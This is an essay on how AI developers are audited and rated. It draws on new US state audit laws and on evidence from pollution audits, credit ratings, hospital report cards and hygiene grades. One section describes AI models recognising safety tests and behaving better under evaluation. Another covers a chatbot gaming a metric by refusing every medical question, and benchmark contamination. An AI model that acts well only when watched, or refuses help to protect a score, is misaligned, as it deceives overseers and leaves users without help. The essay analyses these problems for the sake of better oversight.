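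Voluntary access also depends on the company's continued agreement. Two days before Amodei's announcement, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. British officials therefore could not check the model for themselves in advance, though the refusal doesn't show that the model was unsafe.

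### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to make such audits compulsory. The main duties in its law, SB 315, apply to large developers, and Cooley (2026) gives revenue and computing thresholds that match those in California's SB 53. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the audits start a year later. A company that first meets the thresholds after that will have 90 days before the audit duty begins.

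Each large developer must then hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law sets detailed requirements on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says the independence criteria include restrictions on financial ties.

The auditor tests whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for safety frameworks, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that a framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased model weights and ensures that it follows the framework in practice. Scorecards have found very little public evidence on either subject, so audits could add most here.

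The law also regulates the auditor's access and the publication of results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). How much the public learns will depend on the detail in the published version. Wilson Sonsini notes that only the state attorney general can enforce the law.

Developers will still write their own frameworks, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its framework even if the framework was weak. Ambiguous frameworks will also be hard to audit. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to choose between OpenAI's reading of its framework and its critics' reading before deciding whether OpenAI had complied. But the auditor could at least have examined the internal evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which the critics could not see.

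The Illinois audits will also be limited to the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. A parent worried that a chatbot might encourage a child to self-harm will learn little from these audits. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover emotional dependence and self-harm as well.

### California's register and the White House Accord

California has begun to regulate auditors without requiring large AI developers to hire them. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 in September 2026, along with SB 813, which sets out how verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

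The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the state to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs to comply with state law. They must follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist. Detailed standards for advanced AI do not yet exist, so this requirement may have little effect at first.

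The law bars auditors from assessing their own work or auditing a company in which they have a compromising interest, which does not include reasonable payment for the audit. Nobody may work on an audit if they had material responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill also banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bans them from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company later has a reason to be lenient.

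The register will contain each auditor's contact details, certifications, methods and a short description of its services. Auditors can redact trade secrets from their methods, and the state must say that it does not endorse anyone on the list. AB 1405 requires auditors to give their reports to the companies they audit but does not require anyone to publish them. The reports must list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor failed to assess and any important gaps in access. A business customer could therefore learn a lot by asking a developer for the whole report instead of relying on a registered auditor's approval.

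The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so signatories have no legal duty under it to give the auditor any particular access or to publish the auditor's findings. A signatory could hire a lenient auditor with a narrow remit and still claim to have kept its word.

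### Trade secrets, security and the shortage of auditors

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see. A description of how a company trains its models could be very valuable to a rival, and an auditor who works for several developers might accidentally pass information between them. Companies considering a merger face a similar problem and often use "clean teams", whose members can read confidential documents but take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar arrangements for AI, such as showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, at the developer's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

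These arrangements protect secrets from competitors but also give the developer a reason to withhold information from the public. The proposed remedy is to send disagreements about redactions to an arbitrator. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and OpenAI had to negotiate the wording themselves, and METR's only recourse was to tell readers that something important was missing.

Sharing sensitive material with auditors also creates a security risk, because each organisation that holds it is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Auditors can reduce the risk by leaving the material with the developer and working on the developer's premises or on monitored devices.

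A more ambitious remedy is a secure computing environment where the auditor can test a model but not copy it, and the developer cannot see the tests. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried OpenMined's software for this purpose, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

The shortage of auditors may be harder to fix. An audit of a whole company needs experts in AI, computer security, governance and specialised subjects such as biology. Many people who know the most about advanced AI own shares in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let other team members do so if they disclose it. They also suggest training academics to do part of the work, accrediting auditors, and protecting those who act in good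 faith from lawsuits by companies that dislike the results.

Recruiting more people would not have been enough for the Hugging Face investigation, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take 130,000 hours. Auditors will probably have to keep using AI for this work, and they will need ways to check its conclusions, preferably with models from a company other than the one under investigation.

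METR's prominence is another sign of the shortage of qualified auditors. In 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, investigated OpenAI's agents and tested both companies' monitoring systems. If METR tends to miss a certain kind of problem, the same mistake could mislead the public about both companies. Illinois will need enough qualified auditors for every large developer by 2028. If there are too few, audits may be rushed or done by inexperienced people.

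## Why assessments go wrong

Assessors with enough time and skill can still misjudge a developer. They may go easy on whoever pays them, and the developer may prepare for the test without becoming any safer. Assessors also disagree about what to measure, and a correct finding can be out of date within months.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. To keep auditors honest, the scheme required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

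Plants paid about $500 for an audit on average, but a thorough audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant, cost about $850. So some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with a different arrangement. They picked 233 of 473 plants at random and changed four things there:

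- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, about $950 in the first year, which covered the cost of a proper audit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate third of auditors earned about $1,100 per audit and the least accurate third about $750.

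The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. For soot and dust, 73% of those auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Only 19% of the technical agency's readings at the same plants fell in that range, and the rest were generally much higher. These figures come from *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the team's report for one of its funders. Across all the pollutants, 29% of audits in this group falsely reported that a plant was within the limit.

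The new arrangement cut such false reports by 80%. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants that did not pay them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Average pollution also fell at the plants with the new arrangement, by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In a separate part of the experiment, raising government inspections from two to four a year produced more citations but no significant fall in pollution, according to a preliminary analysis. Duflo and colleagues think this was because any punishment still came several steps after an inspection.

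The four changes were made together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. A simple calculation suggests why they may work better together. Suppose an honest but damning report would cost an auditor $5 million in future business, and rechecks catch 20% of false reports. The fine for a false report would have to exceed $25 million to make honesty pay, because 20% of $25 million is $5 million. If somebody else assigns the auditor and sets the fee, an honest report costs the auditor nothing, so even a small fine is enough.

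Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and rechecks in January 2015, according to 3ie, the funder that published the report.

### Credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrowers usually pay for the grades. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings until S&P began charging borrowers too, and then the gap closed. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds from borrowers that probably paid high fees or had the most to gain from a better rating.

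Some more recent loans allow a finer test of rating agencies' impartiality because their interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. Under a 2005 loan to Disney, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but a further downgrade to A- would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. An impartial agency would ignore these costs. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies were 26% less likely to downgrade a client when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. The pattern was stronger for the most profitable clients and changed little between 2001 and 2016, even though S&P and Moody's made large settlements with the US government over inflated ratings and renewed their promises of impartiality.

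The banks that made these loans charged more when a rating was likely to be too high. Investors who later bought the loans seemed less aware of the problem. Similarly, a big company buying AI services might know how much to discount a report from a developer's favourite auditor, while a member of the public would take the report at face value.

Having someone other than the assessed company pay is only a partial remedy. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants gave a company a higher rating when an important client of the rating agency stood to gain from the company's success, and a lower one when the client had bet against it. An AI assessor paid by customers could have the same problem, because a customer that has built its product on a developer's model would much rather hear that the developer is sound.

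Charging borrowers may also make ratings more accurate. *The Impact of Issuer-Pay on Corporate Bond Rating Properties* reports that after agencies started charging borrowers, they became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies that investors paid. The suggested reason is that a contract with the borrower gives the agency more non-public information. If so, some of the rise that Jiang and colleagues found may reflect better information. The choice of who pays is especially difficult for AI auditors, since only the developer can give them the access they need.

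### How far the comparisons fit AI auditors

Under the Illinois law that will make audits compulsory from 2028, developers will hire their own auditors, as industrial plants did in Gujarat. The law also sets rules on auditors' independence, but Gujarat's independence rules were not enough.

The comparison with Gujarat is looser in other ways. A second team can measure a chimney a few days after the first and get a comparable number, but two teams can honestly disagree about whether an AI company's safety argument is strong. AI auditors also have reputations to protect that are more public than those of a small firm selling $500 reports, so probably few of them would invent data. A more likely failure is a narrow scope or a softened sentence, which rechecking the data would not expose.

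Random assignment would also achieve less if only two or three auditors were qualified. There are so few large developers that losing one client could ruin an auditor, and the auditor would know it was bound to work with the same companies again.

Credit rating agencies are a closer comparison to AI auditors in some respects, since they are established professional firms that have long relationships with their clients. But borrowers default often enough for researchers to find out which ratings were too generous, while an AI auditor who overlooks a small chance of catastrophe may look competent for years.

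Developers can offer assessors free model use and cooperation as well as money. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But it accepts large amounts of free model use from AI companies and depends on their cooperation, which affected some of its drafting in the Hugging Face report. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists model evaluations for xAI and a small pilot for Anthropic among its projects in *Support us*. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) found that rating agencies in India gave higher ratings to companies that also bought other services from them. This is a reason for assessors to disclose the work they do for developers, though such work doesn't prove bias.

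The prospect of a future job can also bias an assessor. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR competes directly with AI companies for staff, so those companies might want to hire its employees. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* found that credit analysts who later joined a company they rated had inflated that company's rating before they left, but not the ratings of other companies. ProMarket describes a study by Kempf that found a milder effect. On average, analysts who moved this way rated their future employers as well as other analysts did, and their performance slipped only in their last year at Moody's. A waiting period before an auditor can join a client would remove some of the temptation, but California dropped one from its auditor law before passing it.

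For AI, the nearest equivalent to the Gujarat reform would be a fund that all large developers pay into. The body running it would choose the auditors and send a second team to repeat part of their work. It would also need to guarantee auditors access to information, or developers could still reward lenient auditors with better information.

### Hospitals that avoided sick patients

Even assessors with no conflict of interest can be misled by what they measure, as happened with the report cards on heart bypass surgery that New York and Pennsylvania introduced in the early 1990s. Both states adjusted hospitals' death rates for how ill the patients were, but the statistics left out things that doctors knew about their patients. A surgeon could therefore improve a score by turning away someone who was sicker than the records showed.

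Suppose 100 people need surgery. Eighty have a 2% chance of dying after it. The other twenty have a 10% chance of dying with surgery and a 20% chance without it, but their records look the same as the others'. If the hospital operates on everyone, it can expect 3.6 deaths, a rate of 3.6%. If it turns the twenty away, its published death rate falls to 2%, but expected deaths among all 100 people rise to 5.6.

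In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for signs that surgeons were avoiding sicker patients, using the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. They compared bypass patients, whom surgeons can choose, with all heart attack patients, whom hospitals mostly have to admit. After report cards were introduced, the average bypass patient in the two states with report cards was about 4% to 5% less ill than before, relative to patients elsewhere. Heart attack patients showed no such drop in illness. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

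The extra operations went to healthier patients, who benefited slightly. Among heart attack patients who had already been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The evidence on deaths was mixed. The one real gain was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

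An AI developer can also avoid difficult cases. If an assessor counts only wrong medical answers, a chatbot that refuses every medical question gets a perfect score, and people who needed help go without it. Dranove and colleagues' method suggests counting everyone who might have been affected. An assessor could sample from all the medical questions users ask and record unhelpful refusals along with dangerous answers.

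### Tuning a model to a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Its questions often end up on the internet and then in training data, sometimes unintentionally. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and a model can solve 60% of the ones it has never seen. If it has memorised the answers to 50, it will get those right and 90 of the remaining 150, for a score of 70%. The extra ten points don't measure how well it will handle a customer's problem.

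A developer can also raise its score by testing many versions of its model and publishing the best result, even if no test questions have leaked. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the ten scores will be about three points too high on average. Retesting the winning version on new questions would remove this advantage.

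Keeping questions secret helps with both problems, as long as the developer cannot record them during the test. The assessor should also say who chose the version it tested and how many attempts the developer had.

### Models that recognise tests

Developers' system cards from 2025 and 2026 describe models whose output during safety tests included remarks that the situation looked artificial or was probably an evaluation. Such a model may behave better in the test than it would with a real user. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but a model may learn to detect tests during training without anyone at the company intending it.

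Suppose a model would do something harmful in 5% of real situations of a certain kind. If it recognises 80% of tests as tests and always behaves well in those, it will misbehave in only 1% of tests. An assessor who runs 100 tests then has a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong, compared with less than 1% if the model could not recognise tests. Running more of the same tests would give a more accurate estimate of the 1% rate in tests, but not of the 5% rate in real situations.

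Anthropic calls this awareness "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" in a draft share prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. A developer may therefore report its tests honestly and still make its models seem safer than they are.

Assessors can make tests more realistic by basing them on records of ordinary use. They can also report how often the model mentioned being tested, and whether it behaved worse when it didn't mention it. This is only a partial check, because a model might recognise a test without saying so. Interpretability researchers look for signs of recognition inside the model, but finding none doesn't prove that the model didn't recognise the test. Evidence from real use is less affected by this problem, so a good assessment should include monitoring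 results and incidents along with test scores.

### Why sustainability raters disagree

Investors use environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings to compare companies. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six leading raters' scores for the same 924 companies in 2014. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.54, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings. Companies shopping for a lenient rater cannot explain the disagreement, because investors rather than the rated companies pay for ESG ratings.

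Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and worked out roughly how each rater combined them. They could then divide the disagreement into three parts:

- **Measurement** accounted for 56%. Two raters may both grade labour practices, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at court cases.
- **Scope** accounted for 38%. One rater includes lobbying and another leaves it out.
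- **Weights** accounted for only 6%. Two raters grade the same things but count them differently.

Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect. A company that scored well with a rater in one category tended to score well with that rater in the others, which suggests that a general impression of the company affected the individual scores. An assessor of AI developers could guard against this by assigning each category to different people who can't see the other scores.

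Berg and colleagues write in a summary for the journal that the raters rarely gave opposite verdicts, but that their differences made it hard to tell the leading companies from average ones. A buyer choosing between the top two AI developers has the same difficulty.

### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose an assessor scores two developers out of 100 on safety testing and disclosure. Developer A gets 80 for testing and 40 for disclosure, while Developer B gets 55 and 75. Which developer ranks first depends on how the assessor combines the two scores.

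| Assessor's choice | Developer A | Developer B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and disclosure count equally | 60 | 65 | B |
| Testing counts for 70%, disclosure for 30% | 68 | 61 | A |
| Equal weights, but B gets 30 for testing because the assessor counts only tests that outsiders have repeated | 60 | 52.5 | A |
| Equal weights, with security added (A gets 70, B gets 40) | 63.3 | 56.7 | A |

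If *w* is the weight on testing, A's score is 40 + 40*w* and B's is 75 − 20*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 35/60, or about 58%. A ranks first above that weight and B below it, so people who agree on every fact should still prefer different developers if their weights for testing fall on opposite sides of 58%. If A had been ahead in both categories, it would have ranked first under any weights.

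The ESG results suggest that disagreements about weights often matter less than disagreements about evidence. This may be less true of AI scorecards, because they are based on many of the same company documents. Either way, readers need the separate scores and the evidence behind them. They can then apply their own weights and see how much they have to change them to alter the ranking.

### Grades that go out of date

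A grade describes a developer at the time the assessor collected the evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 six days later. Its prospectus, as quoted by Hindustan Times, describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Suppose an assessor publishes once a year, three months after it stops collecting evidence, and a developer releases a major model every four months. Just before the next edition, the evidence behind the current grade will be 15 months old, and the developer will have released at least three newer models.

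Assessments can also become outdated when a developer's policies or owners change. Anthropic's current safety framework took effect in July 2026, about a month after the AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence for its summer edition. SpaceX now owns xAI, and a grade for a company's governance means little after a takeover if the new owner can replace the people who made the decisions.

Some evidence about a developer stays relevant longer than other evidence. A test score may be obsolete as soon as the developer replaces the model, but a serious incident the developer once hid remains relevant for years, at least while the same people are in charge. An assessor should therefore date each piece of evidence separately and name the model and policy version it concerns. The assessor should also list the events that would lead it to withdraw a grade, such as a new model or a change of control.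 Evaluators working inside a company could report such changes sooner.

A grade can also come late because the company being graded pays for it. Herpfer and Maturana found that when credit agencies downgraded a client, they took longer if the downgrade would cost the client more.

An assessor's owner can also have conflicts of interest. In 2019, Moody's and S&P, which earn fees from the companies whose credit they rate, each bought one of the ESG raters in Berg and colleagues' study. A reader who had checked either rater's independence before then would need to check again.

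### A checklist for judging an assessor

Few assessors will do well on every question below. A poor answer is a reason to rely on the assessment less, or only for some purposes. An assessor that refuses to answer deserves more suspicion than one that admits a weakness.

- Who pays the assessor, and does the developer give it anything else, such as free model use or other contracts?
- Who chose the assessor, and could the developer replace it or cut off its access after a bad report?
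- Can its staff go straight to a job at the developer?
- Has an independent team repeated any of its work, and what happens if it was wrong?
- Could the developer have known the questions, chosen an unusually safe version or published only its best attempt?
- How often did the model seem to recognise the tests, and did the assessor also look at real use?
- Does the assessor publish separate scores and the evidence for them, and would reasonable changes to the weights alter the ranking?
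- When did it collect the evidence, and has the developer changed its model, policy or owner since?
- Has it ever published a finding that a developer would have paid to avoid?

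## What users and business customers do with an assessment

An assessment changes a user's choice only if the user notices it, understands it, believes it, has an acceptable alternative and thinks the alternative is worth the trouble of switching. Most people can drop out even if no single step looks demanding. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users who would leave if they knew what an assessor knows about its developer. If 30% of them see the assessor's grade, half of those understand it, 60% of those believe it, 70% of those know of another chatbot that would suit them, and half of those think switching is worth the trouble, about 32 people leave. Doubling the share who see the grade would double that number, but making the grade more accurate would not affect the 700 who never see it.

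Several obstacles can keep the AI Safety Index from influencing which chatbot people use. People choose a chatbot in an app store or because a friend uses it, so they may never see the grades on the Future of Life Institute's website. Someone who does see OpenAI's C may think it rates ChatGPT's answers, when it averages things as different as whistleblowing policy and benchmark scores. And a reader who understands the grade may notice that the best developer got only a C+ and decide that switching isn't worth the trouble.

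### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant hygiene grades make the early steps much easier because diners see a large letter at the door just before deciding whether to eat there. Los Angeles County introduced these grade cards in 1998. In a 2003 study, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that restaurants' revenue had not responded to inspection scores before the cards appeared. With the cards, an A raised revenue by about 5%, and inspection scores also rose by about 5%. Jin and Leslie also compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and concluded that grading had cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

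Dranove and Jin repeat the 20% figure in their review, but it is now in serious doubt. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that the result did not hold when they used more hospital data and added illnesses that the law requires doctors to report. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, and illness fell sharply across the region in 1998. The same test found the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

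Suppose Los Angeles and a neighbouring county each have 100 admissions in a normal year, and an outbreak raises both to 125 just before grading starts. When the outbreak ends, admissions in both fall by 20%. If Los Angeles is compared with northern California, which had no outbreak, the grades appear to have caused the whole fall, but a comparison with the neighbouring county suggests they had no effect.

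In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their conclusion, but they report that the fall is pronounced only when compared with central and northern California. Compared with the rest of Southern California, it is statistically insignificant, as one would expect if the outbreak explains it. Grading could also have improved restaurants outside the county, for example in chains with branches on both sides of the county line, which would hide a real effect. Ho and colleagues say that a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, and that study designs strict enough to avoid false positives could miss a substantial benefit. It therefore remains unclear whether the grades prevented any hospital admissions.

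The revenue result suggests that diners noticed the grades and acted on them. The higher inspection scores are harder to interpret, since inspectors may have become more generous. *Fudging the Nudge*, Daniel Ho's study of over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found problems with how grading worked in practice. According to the Transparency Policy Project's summary, these included grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York. Diners have little reason to keep reading the grades if they learn that nearly every restaurant has an A.

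How an assessor presents a grade also affects how people respond to it. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting San Francisco's hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. The researchers, working with the city and Yelp, then added an alert only to the pages of restaurants below the same threshold, and intentions fell by a further 9%. The alert added little information to the score, but it was harder to miss and easier to understand. It also made restaurants less likely to receive a second alert. For AI, this suggests that a plain warning where people download an app might do more than a detailed scorecard elsewhere, though diners can switch restaurants more easily than chatbot users can replace an assistant that has information about their work.

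### The reaction to OpenAI's Pentagon contract

In early 2026 many people turned against OpenAI over a military contract rather than a grade in an assessment. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February the Trump administration broke with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the department, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026).

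Outlook Business' *‘Cancel ChatGPT' Movement* (2026) quotes the part of the contract that OpenAI released, which let the department use OpenAI's models on its classified network for "all lawful purposes", subject to the law and to established safety protocols. OpenAI said its technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It claimed the agreement had more safeguards than any previous classified AI agreement, including Anthropic's, because OpenAI kept control of its safety systems and its security-cleared staff would stay involved. Critics suspected that "all lawful purposes" still allowed the uses OpenAI said it had excluded. Outsiders could not tell from the excerpt who was right.

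*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the app-data company Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app were 295% higher on Saturday 28 February than the day before. Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store that day, and on 2 March its US downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

A rise of 295% means that Saturday's uninstalls were almost four times Friday's, but we can't tell how many people that was without Friday's number. Large percentage rises can start from a small number. Lee reports that one-star reviews rose by 775% on Saturday, 100% on Sunday and 480% on Monday, when there were just over 5,000, which means there were only about 50 on Friday.

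The average daily percentage change is also a poor baseline. Lee contrasts the 295% with an average day-over-day change of 9% in the previous month. Steady growth of 9% a day would multiply uninstalls thirteenfold in 30 days, so the average presumably comes from numbers that jump up and down. If uninstalls double one day and halve the next, the average change is +25%, even though they are back where they started. Comparing the number of daily uninstalls is better. From 28 February to 3 March, they averaged three times the level of the previous 30 days, so the spike was real and lasted at least four days.

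Chaining the daily changes together gives a calmer picture of the other measures.

| US figures | Fri 27 Feb | Sat 28 Feb | Sun 1 Mar | Combined change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% | 6% below Thursday |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – | About double Thursday's by Saturday |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% | 17% below Friday |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% | 27% above Thursday |

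ChatGPT's 13% fall in downloads on Saturday did little more than cancel Friday's rise. Its daily users fell over a weekend, when some people don't use it for work, and were only 2% down on the previous week. But if that 2% compares seven-day averages, the drop after the announcement could have been larger, because only two of the seven days came after it. A 7% fall on those two days would be enough to lower the average by 2%.

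Claude's growth started from a much smaller base. Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. If that ratio holds in the US, a 27% increase in Claude's daily users would reduce ChatGPT's by less than half a percent, even if every new user switched from ChatGPT.

Other factors may also have brought users to Claude. Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing memories from other chatbots, which made switching easier for people who already wanted to. Claude had also been climbing the App Store chart for weeks, from 124th place on 28 January to the twenties by 22 February, although early news of the dispute may have contributed. Downloads of Google's Gemini rose by 9%, compared with the usual 2%, even though Gemini wasn't involved in the dispute. Some of Claude's new users may simply have read about AI in the news and downloaded the app at the top of the chart.

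### Counting the people who quit

The boycott campaign QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million supporters in early March. Outlook Business reported that 2.5 million people had pledged to unsubscribe. According to KTVU, the same total covered cancelled subscriptions, promises to give up ChatGPT and social media posts about the boycott. KTVU's description is much looser, since someone who shares a post may still use ChatGPT or may never have used it. Both reports rely on the campaign's own count.

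The 2.5 million supporters QuitGPT claimed equal less than 0.3% of the more than 900 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. OpenAI said in September that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users. If the two figures count the same thing, ChatGPT gained about 300 million users in six months. The boycott did not stop ChatGPT from growing, though it might have grown faster without the boycott.

The total number of users doesn't show what happened to the people who left in February. Someone who deletes the app can still use the website, keep paying for a subscription or reinstall the app a week later. The useful figure would be the share of those people who were still away after one month and after six, compared with people who had uninstalled in an ordinary week. Sensor Tower's post stops at 3 March, when people were still newly angry. The campaign lasted longer, and Caswell (2026) was still reporting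 on it in June in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

People also had different reasons for leaving. QuitGPT's website listed political donations by OpenAI's leaders, a claim that US immigration authorities used its technology to screen résumés, and the company's alleged spending against state AI laws. These complaints are about motives and principles, which are hard to grade on a scorecard. OpenAI's published safety grade did not change between Friday and Saturday, so the episode provides little evidence of how users would respond if the grade fell.

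Some people who switched to Claude may also have misunderstood Anthropic's relationship with the military. Lee writes that Anthropic declined a partnership with the Pentagon, but US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations. Claude was a reasonable choice for people who objected to the two uses Anthropic had refused, but not for people who wanted a chatbot with no military ties.

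### How organisations check a supplier

A company buying AI for thousands of employees can ask for information that individual users never see. Many buyers begin with a questionnaire. eWeek recommends asking for current evaluation results, independent tests where they exist, incident-handling procedures, monitoring after release, and an explanation of any important change to the developer's safety commitments.

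How useful a developer's answers are depends on how the buyer words the questions. Almost every developer, careful or careless, will say yes to "Do you test your models for security flaws?" A careless developer will find it harder to satisfy a request for the latest test report, with its date, the model version and the number of flaws still open. The buyer should also have the important answers written into the contract, so that the developer faces consequences if they are false.

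Certification can save the buyer some of this work. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certification body checks that the organisation does these things and returns for follow-up audits. But the standard doesn't set a minimum score for models, so two certified developers can sell models of very different quality.

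A buyer should therefore not rely on the logo alone. The certificate's scope may leave out the product the buyer wants. A separate document, the statement of applicability, lists the controls the organisation has adopted and its reasons for omitting others. Developers also normally choose and pay the certification body, much as the factories in Gujarat paid their auditors.

A contract gives the buyer some protection even if the buyer has misjudged the developer. It can limit what the developer does with the buyer's data, require prompt notice of incidents and model changes, and let the buyer leave without penalty if the developer weakens its safeguards. The limit on liability is especially important because it can leave the buyer with most of a loss. If a leak costs a hospital $5 million and the contract caps compensation at a year's fees of $200,000, the hospital bears $4.8 million of the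 loss, even if the developer firmly promised confidentiality.

Audit rights let the buyer, or someone it appoints, inspect the developer's records. A large bank may be able to negotiate these rights and pay experts to exercise them. A small firm will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms and rely on reports prepared for all customers, so it should check that those reports cover the service it is buying.

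### A supplier that passed its checks

The US military vetted Anthropic about as thoroughly as any customer could. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the process. Defence officials investigated the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 Claude received the highest levels of federal cloud-security authorisation for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. In July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new model without Anthropic's supervision before using it.

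Anthropic's terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout this period, and the department had not treated the bans as a security risk. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to remove all limits on lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two bans. It argued that Claude could not yet be relied on to fight without human control, and that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible.

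On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Outlook Business notes that no American company had received the label before.

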